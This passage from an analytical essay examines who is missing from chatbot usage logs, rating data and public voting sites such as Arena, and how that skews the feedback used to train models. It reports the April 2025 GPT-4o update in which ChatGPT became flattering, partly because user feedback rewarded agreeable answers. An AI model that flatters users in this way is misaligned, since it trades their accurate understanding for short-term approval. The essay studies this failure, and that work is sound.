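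Distrust of accuracy is especially relevant to feedback because it is a judgement about the answers themselves. Someone who simply has no need for a chatbot might rate two answers just as a user would, but someone who expects chatbots to get things wrong might well mark down a confident answer and favour one that sends the reader to a pharmacist. Three-quarters of Pew's non-users gave inaccuracy as at least a minor reason. The smaller studies agree but provide little extra evidence. In *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a study of how people learn with chatbots, mistrust of the facts was the main reason among non-users, but only six people gave it. Among participants who avoided chatbots specifically for learning, 35 said better accuracy might change their minds and 23 said a recommendation from experts or teachers might, but 61% had no intention of using chatbots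 for learning at all.

Moral objections are harder to count, since neither Pew nor Eurostat included one among its answer options. The most detailed evidence comes from scientists who write computer programs, a group that knows the technology fairly well. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that non-adopters in this group gave in their own words. The environment came up 25 times, the conduct of AI companies, including how they train their models, 24 times, and general mistrust 13 times. These are counts of comments within the ethical category, so they rank the objections but don't show how many scientists hold them. Some scientists raised the environment without being shown a list of reasons, which is evidence against attributing the 62% in Inflection's survey entirely to prompting.

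One of those scientists wrote, "I will only use AI tools if I am desperate". A developer's records would count this person as a user, but an atypical one who brings only problems that nothing else has solved. Better answers might win over someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable, but not someone with a moral objection to how the company obtained its training data. That person also has good reason to decline when asked to rate answers.

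The fear of losing skills is common among people who use AI, so it may do more to limit use than to prevent it. Eight in ten of Gallup's young respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder in future, and 42% expected AI to harm their ability to think carefully about information. The learning question referred to AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster, which makes a yes more likely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of how people deal with chatbots' errors, one of the five non-users liked being allowed to use their own brain. Another participant used chatbots, but not for university work, "because I want to do my work myself". Among the programming scientists, worry about the loss of programming ability in general came up just twice. Five more comments expressed the closely related feeling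 that writing one's own code is part of doing the job properly.

Only 3% of Pew's non-users called fear of being judged a major reason, and 85% said it was no reason at all. People don't readily admit to caring what others think, so the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to rival the other reasons. Social pressure may mainly lead people who use AI to keep quiet about it. Gallup's employed respondents had reason to do so, since 69% said they would put more trust in work done without AI and 28% in work done with its help. If so, surveys that rely on self-reported use would slightly overstate non-use.

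### Gender and knowledge of AI

Whether women use AI less than men depends on the country and on what counts as use. In the United States, the gap in overall use has closed. Pew found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots in 2026, a difference within the margin of error. In 2024, men led by 11 points. In the EU, the figures were 35% for men and 30% for women, and among Irish internet users they were 47% and 37%. The gap was much wider in the Italian study. After adjustment for age, region and other traits, women's odds of using chatbots were roughly 0.4 times men's. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so if half of the men in a group used chatbots, about 29% of otherwise similar women would.

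Even where men and women are equally likely to use chatbots, men use them more often. In Pew's survey, 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily. A log of conversations would therefore contain more from men even if equal numbers of men and women had signed up. The British study found that men were more likely to use language models as practical tools and for role-play, and less likely to use them for personal support. Pew also found that American women were slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support. Women are also more pessimistic about AI. Over the next 20 years, 33% expect it to affect them badly and 17% expect it to do them good, while men are about evenly split.

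It is often assumed that people stay away from AI because they don't understand it, and that they'd come round if someone explained it to them. Education does go with use. In the EU, 49% of people with a high level of formal education had used generative AI, against 22% of those with little or none. Attitudes are another matter. Pew asked people how much they had heard about AI and whether they thought it would be good or bad for society:

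| Heard or read about AI | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 39% | 8% |
| A little | 13% | 41% | 16% |
| Nothing at all | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The remaining respondents expected equal good and bad effects. The bottom row covers only 127 people, but half of them had no view, a share too large to be chance. People who had heard more were much more likely to have an opinion, and that opinion was more often negative than positive. Having heard a lot about AI isn't the same as understanding it, and a one-time survey can't show how someone's view would change if they learned more. Still, adults under 30 have heard more about AI and use chatbots more than any other age group, and they are also the most pessimistic about its effect on society. Teaching people about AI would probably help those who don't know how to use it, but these results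 give little reason to think it would make people who decline AI tools enthusiastic about them.

### People who try AI and stop

People who used a chatbot for a month and then quit are the best-informed non-users, because they know what the answers are like and either rejected them or found them not worth the trouble. The big surveys are poor at identifying these people. Japan's survey counts them as users because they once tried a chatbot. Eurostat counts them as non-users after three months without use, along with people who have never tried the tools. Pew moved them from users to non-users when it changed its question from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". Asking the same people both questions would identify those who quit.

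Press coverage of people giving up AI goes further than the evidence supports. *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, 2026) covers a survey by Future, the publisher of the technology site TechRadar. According to one headline in the article, heavy daily use fell by 31% in a year; according to another, 31% of people are abandoning AI in favour of human interaction. These are quite different claims, and neither headline is a safe basis for estimating how many people have quit.

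Light use is better documented. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026), a post by DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg, who blogs as yegg, collects several American surveys. One, from the Searchlight Institute, found that 58% of people had used or tried AI, and that half of those did so once a month or less. Some people counted as non-users are also light users. In Inflection's survey, about one in ten "non-users" mentioned that they did use chatbots now and then and had just skipped a week.

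Unlike people who never use AI tools, occasional users and people who quit leave some data. A developer may hold the few conversations they had, possibly including the one that put them off. But an abandoned account looks the same whether its owner was offended by the answers, worried about privacy or no longer needed help writing letters.

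## What usage logs leave out

Someone who gives up on a chatbot leaves a few conversations behind, but the rules for turning company records into a dataset may exclude them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, describes its rules in unusual detail and lists what they removed. Software sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and purpose, and nobody read the messages. The list of exclusions makes the study useful for learning to audit a log. For each one, an auditor can ask whose conversations it removes and what those people were using the chatbot for.

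The exclusions affect even the study's simplest result. In June 2025, people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day through ChatGPT's consumer plans, and the authors estimate that 73% were unrelated to work. The total covers everyone on those plans, but the 73% comes from a sample that excludes several groups. Applying it to the total assumes that the excluded people used ChatGPT for the same things as the rest.

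### What each exclusion removes

The sample excludes all conversations from users who had opted out of training. These users are presumably warier about privacy than most, and some will be handling other people's confidential information. The sample begins in May 2024, just after opting out became easier. According to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), ChatGPT tied the training setting to chat history until April 2024, so users who opted out of training also lost their chat history. Once the settings were separated, people with much milder objections could opt out too.

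The study also excluded users who gave their age as under 18, but not minors who lied about their age or gave none. Tutoring and teaching still made up about 10% of the remaining messages, and including more schoolchildren's homework would probably raise that share. A group missing from a study may still be in the training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford review of six developers' policies, infer that OpenAI probably trains on teenagers' chats by default. An auditor therefore needs the exclusion rules for the training data as well as those for a published study.

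Since April 2024, people have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in. Chatterji and colleagues excluded these users, whom they describe as a minority, because the users' messages were available only from March 2025. The omission matters because someone who is trying a chatbot for the first time, or is unwilling to give an email address, has more in common with people who decline AI assistance than a subscriber does.

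When people delete some of their chats, usage logs lose those conversations but keep the rest. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found that 66 of 211 British chatbot users had at some time deleted their chat history. Whether deletion skews a log came up in the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, when the company resisted an order to keep chats that it would normally have erased. The court observed in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) that OpenAI's argument implied no material difference between the deleted logs and the retained ones. But chats that users delete themselves probably differ from those they keep, since people are more likely to delete a chat about a medical worry than one about a recipe. Later researchers can't check this, because OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from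 its systems within 30 days.

Removing banned accounts from usage logs also removes many attempts at misuse. This matters little to a developer studying how long answers should be, but it eliminates some of the best evidence of how often people ask for dangerous help. Removing closed accounts eliminates the conversations that put people off ChatGPT.

The largest gap in subject matter probably comes from leaving out business, enterprise and education plans. A nurse whose hospital pays for ChatGPT, or a student whose university does, may use it all day without any of their messages entering the sample. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), a later analysis with similar limits, acknowledges that leaving out these plans and Codex understates use at work and in education. A topic's share of messages can also fall because users move to other products. Technical help fell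 from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had switched to coding tools outside ChatGPT, so the fall may not reflect less interest in programming.

Some users are left out of the analysis even after sampling. To study occupations, the researchers used a subset of about 130,000 users whose jobs and education an outside vendor could find in public sources, a group unlikely to include many retired nurses. They also reported no group of fewer than 100 users, so in their example, 99 anaesthetists would be merged into a broader category or omitted.

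The study's measure of satisfaction also misses users who leave without replying to an answer. Software checked each user's next message for signs of pleasure or annoyance, and by July 2025 good signs outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. When there was no next message, the software had to mark the case "unknown", whether the user had left content or had closed the app after a poor answer.

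### Counting messages and counting people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ten of them send 30 messages a week each, and 2% of their messages are about health. The other 90 send two messages a week each, and 20% of theirs are about health, because they mostly turn to the chatbot when something is wrong. An analyst who samples messages at random will find that 9% are about health. An analyst who gives each person equal weight will get 18%. Both figures are right, but the first mostly reflects the ten heavy users, who send almost two-thirds of the messages.

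For their main sample, Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and took one message from each, so a user with forty short conversations had forty times as many chances to appear as a user with one long conversation. They then adjusted the weights to follow the total number of messages sent. For the subset of 130,000 users, they built two samples. The first, of 1.58 million messages, represents people in proportion to how much they write. The second takes at most six messages from each person, which stops heavy users from dominating. A regular user can still supply six messages while someone who wrote only once supplies one, so regular users count for more unless the analyst averages each person's messages first.

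A group's share of messages can differ from its share of users. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages, but they may make up a smaller share of users and simply write more. The difference matters because age groups use ChatGPT for different things. About 23% of messages from users under 26 were related to work, and the share rose with age until it dropped to 16% among those who gave their age as 66 or over. A developer who trained on a simple random sample of messages would be learning largely from people aged 18 to 25.

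In the study, about 80% of weekly active users in the months after ChatGPT's launch had typically masculine first names, and by June 2025 the share was 48%. These percentages exclude users whose names the authors couldn't classify. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide, though typically masculine names still predominate in countries including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. That analysis omits countries where at least half of active users have names that can't be classified.

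*How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 study, described adoption as "resembling the general adult population". Users' names support that description only for gender. People aged 18 to 25 make up far less than 46% of adults. Age gaps seem to be narrowing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that over the past year the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country, by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. But a user base could match the population on age and gender and still include nobody who refuses to use AI.

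Message counts also give more weight to people who joined early and stayed. Chatterji and colleagues found that earlier sign-ups consistently sent more messages per person than later ones. In OpenAI's 2026 data, users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A newcomer who is still unsure about the product therefore has less influence on a message sample than someone who has used it for years.

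### Training defaults

King and colleagues examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. The table shows their findings and Anthropic's later change.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Accounts from 13, probably used for training |
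| Anthropic | Yes, since 2025 | Yes | No accounts allowed |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Used for training only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes | No clear route | Accounts from 13, probably used for training |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Accounts allowed, not used for training |
| Amazon | Yes, according to a notice in the chatbot | None specified | Unclear |

Two of the cells are unclear because King and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that Google describes no clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists one, and they say both that Amazon allows teenage accounts and that it doesn't. OpenAI confirmed its default in a policy updated in March 2026. Like OpenAI, the other developers generally leave business customers' data out of training, so the gap in data on workplace use affects training as well as research.

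Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) justifies training on Copilot chats by the "greater breadth and diversity" of real consumers' conversations. These conversations come only from people who use Copilot and have not opted out of training, though this group is more diverse than forty hired contractors.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a pop-up asking existing users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether the company could train on their chats. After 8 October 2025, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Their choice applies to new chats and old ones they resume. Anthropic keeps these chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. A researcher who later wanted to compare the two groups would have years of conversations from users who allowed training but only a month's worth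 from those who refused.

The choice has already limited outside research. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups put questions to software that read about 250,000 conversations for each group. For the sample from Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic included only consumers who had "opted in" to training. Under the opt-out system, some of those people may have done no more than leave the setting on. Anthropic mentions no such restriction for the two samples of ordinary Claude chats, though all three left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. (An API lets other companies build a model into their own products.)

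### The missing opt-out rate

None of the six developers appears to have published the share of its users who opt out. The closest estimate comes from Malki and colleagues' survey, in which 15 of the 211 British users, or 7%, had opted out. With so few people, the true figure for similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment to avoid attracting people especially concerned about it. But they recruited through Prolific, where people answer surveys for small payments, and those people may be less worried than most about sharing their data.

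The figure is low partly because only 61 of the 211 knew they could opt out. At most a quarter of those who knew had done so. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British people who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024, and 14% knew about the option. Awareness may have grown since, though DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative, so it has an interest in that result. People might opt out far more often through a pop-up they can't skip, like Anthropic's, than through a switch in a settings menu, so the 7% may not apply to Claude.

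Limited evidence hints at who opts out. Malki and colleagues found higher odds of opting out among people aged 35 to 44 than among those aged 25 to 34, and among people who used chatbots for work or used several chatbots. Weekly users had lower odds than monthly users. If that pattern held, the logs would be losing light users, who already count for little in a message sample. But the researchers tested many traits at once with only 15 people who had opted out, so a few different answers could have changed these results. Profound, an analytics company, reports in a summary of its American research that knowing an assistant's training policy predicts protective behaviour better than worrying about privacy does, but it does not give the figures. Opt-outs might therefore remove informed users from the logs more than worried ones.

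Without the opt-out rate, nobody outside the company can correct for the people who opted out. Suppose 10% of the conversations in a log are about health, and people who opted out have as many conversations as other users but ask about health twice as often. If 7% of users opted out, the true share for all users is 10.7%, and the log is close enough for most purposes. If 40% opted out, the true share is 14%, but the log still shows 10%.

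Correcting a usage log for age and country requires knowing what share of each group appears in it. It also requires the data to be missing at random, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, those in the log and those missing from it have the same preferences. Two 40-year-old women in Leeds may match on everything in the company's records, yet one opted out and the other didn't. The reason they chose differently could also affect what they ask and which answers they like.

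OpenAI could publish the opt-out rates without reading any messages. The growth figures in the 2025 study came from a table of daily message counts for every consumer account, along with the user's country and any age they had given. Adding each account's training setting to that table would show how much of ChatGPT's use is missing from the logs, and from which groups.

### Private matters that users keep back

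A person can use a chatbot every day and still keep whole subjects out of the log. When Malki and colleagues asked people what they would be willing to tell a chatbot if the information were relevant to the task, 21% were "not at all willing" to share their health and medical history, 33% their personal life and relationships, 48% material from work and 93% their bank details. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their leisure time and 29% of those who used them at work said they did not use them with sensitive information at all.

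Malki and colleagues found that women were less willing than men to share personal information. Women's odds of being willing to share were about a quarter of men's for sexual orientation and about half for budget and purchases. A log with equal numbers of men and women may therefore still cover the two groups' private concerns unequally.

Usage logs do contain many private conversations. More than a third of Malki and colleagues' respondents used chatbots for personal or health topics. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than the contents of their email, but still used ChatGPT. According to DuckDuckGo, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors, as had 56% of self-described AI enthusiasts. If these figures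 are right, developers have many confidential conversations to learn from, but a disproportionate share come from AI enthusiasts.

It is also hard to tell whether a topic is rare in usage logs because few people raise it or because people withhold it. In Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection accounted for just 1.9% of messages, whereas Zao-Sanders's 2025 analysis of online posts ranked therapy and companionship as the top use. Chatterji and colleagues reasonably reply that posts on sites such as Reddit are unlikely to be representative. But their own sample may undercount these conversations, because it leaves out deleted chats and people who opted out, and both could easily contain a disproportionate share of them.

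Other users raise a private subject but leave out the details. About 27% of Malki and colleagues' respondents had removed sensitive information from their prompts, and some found this made the answers worse. "I feel the responses I get back are too generic", one wrote. If Maureen asked about "a tablet" without naming the drug or the patient's condition, a careful model could give her only general advice. In the log, she would appear dissatisfied with a sensible answer to the question as written.

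ChatGPT's Temporary Chat setting, which keeps a conversation out of training, lets people opt out one subject at a time. Someone could leave training on for a year while asking for help with recipes and letters, then use a temporary chat to ask about a lump, and the company's records would still count them as having allowed training.

Profound's research suggests that people object more to humans reading their conversations than to models being trained on them. In an experiment where users chose between priced options, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, nearly four times what they would pay to stop training. The amount rose with the sensitivity of the task. A credible promise that no employee will read a chat might therefore bring more medical and legal questions into the logs than a better explanation of training would. However, what people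 say they would pay is weak evidence of what they would type.

### Conversations given by consent

Some datasets contain only conversations that people expressly agreed to share. The best known is WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot that a third party built on OpenAI's models. Researchers can read the messages, which users agreed to release publicly for research. Nobody is included merely because they overlooked a setting.

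WildChat is public, so it is much easier to audit than a company log, but it is no more representative. Agreeing to publish a conversation is a bigger step than letting one company train on it, so people with something to hide have more reason to stay away or keep to safe subjects. A company log covers far more people, including many who would never volunteer. I expect the log to be the better source for finding out what ordinary users ask, and WildChat to be better for checking a method in public.

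OpenAI and Anthropic have both used WildChat as a stand-in for private conversations. Anthropic ran its research partners' questions on WildChat before running them on Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues, who could not read ChatGPT users' messages, tested their sorting software by comparing its labels with human judgments on WildChat, and released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages so that others could check them. These tests measure how well the software sorts messages from people willing to publish them. It may do worse on messages from guarded users who leave out details. Researchers could test it on ChatGPT messages by asking users for permission to read a few of their chats, but the sample would include only users who agreed.

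## Who supplies the ratings

Most logged conversations have no rating. Cider Chat, an AI assistant in Google's in-house coding software, shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with every answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of use by 372 randomly sampled Google programmers. They sent about 36,000 messages and rated the answers to about 200 (0.6%).

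The 200 ratings came from only about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one person, so at least two-thirds of the programmers in the study rated nothing in nine weeks. Nam and colleagues also sampled only the tool's more regular users, those who had made more than ten requests. That threshold, based on the median, excluded roughly half of the 10,000 or more users, including anyone who tried Cider Chat three times and gave up.

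A low rating rate skews the feedback only if the rated answers differ from the unrated ones, as they probably do. Suppose 10% of answers disappoint the user. If disappointed users give a rating 3% of the time and satisfied users 0.33% of the time, the overall rate is 0.6%, as at Google, but half of the ratings are thumbs down. A developer who treated these ratings as representative would conclude that half of all answers had failed. Using ratings to compare two versions of a model is safer, since the same habits affect both. But that comparison is also skewed if one version changes which users give ratings, as a model that delights some of its users might.

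Nam and colleagues blame the low rate on people's reluctance to interrupt their work. Poor design may also contribute. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected the feedback tools in 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several shopping sites. They found that the tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and gave people little reason to take part. Each of these faults probably skews the feedback towards confident users who already know the product well.

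### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

A developer can also infer people's opinions from what they type next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of every message that followed an answer. It labeled about 7% of all messages negative and about 1% positive. The combined 8% is over 13 times the rate for the buttons. When a message had both a thumb and a non-neutral label, the two tended to agree, but there were only 32 such cases.

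This method includes people who would never press a button, but it leaves out others. A third of the conversations had only one message, so there was no reply to read. The method also works better on people who show their feelings. One programmer writes "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", while another who is just as annoyed politely rephrases the question and gets the label "neutral". When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with about 75% of the neutral labels. If the other quarter expressed some feeling, the software missed opinions in about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as it found.

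The tone of replies also depends on the product. At Google, complaints outnumbered praise by about seven to one, while Chatterji and colleagues found far more positive signs than negative ones on ChatGPT. The two teams classified messages differently, but the tasks people were doing probably matter too. A programmer whose code still fails has to write back and say so, whereas someone who got a usable recipe may write "thanks" or nothing.

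Nam and colleagues also found that programmers who didn't use Cider Chat in the second four weeks had tended to write more negative messages in the first four. The correlation was only 0.15, too weak to predict what any one person would do. Still, if unhappy users are even slightly more likely to leave, each new batch of data contains a little less of their criticism than the last.

### Users who choose between two answers

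ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The user wrote the question, so nobody is better placed to judge whether an answer meets the need behind it. But the user doesn't have to read either answer carefully, and may click on one just to get past the comparison. Companies check paid raters by giving them questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. Neither check works well with users, because the company doesn't choose what they ask.

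Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless clickers. The two answers come from two different models, A and B, and the developer knows that people in general prefer A's answers with some probability, μ. Each user has an attentiveness score, η, between 0 (picks at random) and 1 (chooses as the population does). The probability that the user picks A is then:

P(picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

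The method needs only each user's record of choices. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness from their choices, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The developer then trains only on choices from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a threshold. Cai and Li report that this improved the resulting model.

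Suppose A writes long, reassuring answers and B writes short ones, and 73% of people prefer A's, as in the example of the missed tablet. With plenty of choices from each user, the estimates would come out like this:

| User | Picks A | Estimated attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses as the population does | 73% | 1 |
| Pays attention half the time | 61.5% | 0.5 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Maureen, who reads both and always prefers the short one | 0% | 0 |

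Maureen is the most consistent person in the table, but the model can't represent someone who reliably disagrees with the majority. It gives her the same score as someone who isn't reading, and the developer discards her choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kinds of questions they ask and analysing each group separately. Grouping them by taste might keep Maureen's choices, if the data included enough people like her.

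Light users are hard to screen because they leave so few ratings. If someone picks A in three out of five comparisons, that record is about equally consistent with careful rating and random clicking. A developer has to either accept these users' ratings without being able to check them or drop them, and dropping them removes occasional users, who already contribute the fewest ratings.

The method also depends on where μ comes from. If users pick A 60% of the time, 60% of them may prefer A and everyone may be paying attention, or everyone may prefer A and most of the clicks may be random. It's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Cai and Li recommend using outside knowledge, for instance by having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of examples. In that case, a user counts as attentive if they agree with the experts, and the method no longer measures what users in general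 prefer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback contributed to the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter people, though how much is uncertain. The first of OpenAI's two published explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting enough for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may please someone at first but make them trust the product less by the end of the month, and a thumbs up records only the first reaction.

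In its second explanation, published on 2 May, OpenAI gave thumbs ratings a more limited role. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. It had also seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not estimate how much each change contributed.

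OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for flattery and did not explicitly tell its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of them were more worried about changes in tone and style. Thumbs ratings from a representative sample of users might not have prevented the problem, because people who never rate responses may enjoy flattery just as much as those who do. OpenAI could check this by comparing how regular raters and non-raters behaved under the two versions, such as whether they kept coming back.

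The launch finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery before launches, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testers' judgement, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

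OpenAI also said it might add an "alpha" phase in which users who want to give direct feedback try a model before launch. This could introduce a new skew. These volunteers would probably write more useful comments than random users, but they would also be among the product's keenest users, so the company would still need another way to learn what indifferent or wary people think.

### Public voting sites

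Arena, also known as LMArena, asks visitors for a question, shows them answers from two unnamed models and invites them to vote. University researchers launched the site in 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of it. It is now a large business. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month. Angelopoulos compares the site to a democracy in which voting "allows us to represent people".

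Those totals work out at about 12 votes for every 100 conversations. At Google, 2% of conversations contained a rating. Arena gives people a reason to vote by naming the two models only afterwards. Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, does the same. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a release of Compar:IA data containing 641,277 turns of conversation and about 208,000 reactions, roughly one for every three turns. A site built around voting can evidently get far more votes than a pair of small buttons can. But its visitors go there to compare chatbots, which few people would choose to do.

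Arena does not limit each person to one vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies the site's log from May 2023 to August 2024, which contains about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes it analyses. The 6% of identifiers that appeared over a period of a month or more cast 29%. The identifiers come from network addresses, so people in the same office could share one, and a person who votes at home and at work could have two.

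Little else is known about the voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a release of about 136,000 votes from spring and summer 2025 and found no information on age, sex or country. The only clue to who was asking was the language of the question. The four most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Spanish and Hindi were not among them, though both have many times more speakers than Polish, so the mix of languages does not match the world's population well.

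The questions tell us slightly more. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, sorted about 124,000 English questions from 2024 and 2025 by topic:

| Topic | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Looking for information | 38% |
| Writing | 19% |
| Practical guidance | 16% |
| Coding | 13% |
| Mathematics | 6.7% |
| Casual conversation | 3.9% |
| Images and other media | 3.8% |

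Coding and mathematics together make up about a fifth of Arena questions. In the ChatGPT study, technical help had fallen to about 5% of messages by July 2025. The categories may not match exactly, and programmers had other tools by then, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Arena attracts more technical people, or more people setting technical tests. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* also sorts questions by field, such as medicine or law, and treats this as evidence of users' occupations. This evidence is weak, because if Maureen's daughter asked about the missed tablet, her question would be counted under medicine even though she isn't a nurse.

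#### How voters change

Even a fixed group of voters may change its standards over time. Arena lets people vote that both answers are bad, an option that many rating screens lack. Chen and colleagues measured how often people rejected both answers from pairs of models that had not changed since their release. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged about 17% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

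A change in who votes could produce this result, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues tested that by tracking votes from the same identifiers over time, and found that these votes also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier ones. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, topic and apparent difficulty of the questions. The simplest explanation is that people had got used to better AI elsewhere and expected more.

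Arena voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A developer can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than thumbs ratings, which depend on each person's idea of a good answer. People who have never used a chatbot lack the experience that seems to have made Arena's voters harder to please, so they might accept answers that regular users reject. Their distrust might instead make them even harsher than regular users. We can't tell which from Arena's votes, because non-users don't vote there.

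#### The critics and the replies

In the best-known criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. One company tested 27 versions. If several versions are equally good, the highest score is partly luck, so publishing only that score exaggerates the model's quality.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It estimated that private testing inflates a model's rating by around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the model's expected share of wins against an equal opponent from 50% to less than 52%. It added that this inflation shrinks towards zero as new people vote. New votes are a good remedy for luck, but they don't correct for a taste that Arena's voters share. If those voters like long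 answers with headings more than other people do, another million votes from the same kind of visitor will only measure that preference more precisely.

A developer can also train a model to suit these voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 did well on Arena, but it differed from the version Meta released. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and tightened its rules. The new rules deal with disclosure, so a company can still tune a model to Arena's voters if it releases the same model to everybody.

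Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct, citing a case where they preferred an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge profits when developers lose faith in free votes. Voters also knew why they had asked their questions, which Surge did not, but that doesn't justify preferring an answer that is factually wrong.

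In a larger test, Fradkin and colleagues found that voters favoured more accurate answers but often chose less accurate ones. They had an AI model score the accuracy of every answer in their sample. When two answers had different scores and the voter picked a winner or declared a tie, the higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. It won 64% of the time when the answers fell into different accuracy bands (low, middle or high). The AI model's scoring mistakes would tend to push both figures towards 50%. Accuracy was also the quality voters valued most once the researchers allowed for length, layout and tone.

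The voters also differ a good deal in their tastes. In a simulation based on their votes, Fradkin and colleagues gave each user the model that best suited them. For 53% of users, this was not the model that was best for the average user. A ranking based on average votes doesn't show this disagreement, which exists even among people who like comparing chatbots. Adding the people who stay away might change the ranking, but only if their tastes differ from the voters' on average, not merely if they are more varied.

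Scale AI, another data-labelling company, opened a rival site called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the site takes votes from contributors in more than 100 countries and ranks models separately by region, profession and age, while other platforms draw "mostly tech enthusiasts". Knowing voters' ages and professions is a clear improvement on Arena. But contributors are unpaid and take part for free access to expensive models, which would not tempt anyone who doesn't want to use AI.

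Scale AI also lets raters skip any vote or opt out of voting altogether, so that "every vote reflects genuine choice". This probably makes each vote more sincere, but when people skip a vote because their opinion is mild or mixed, that opinion is missing from the data.

### Paid raters and volunteers

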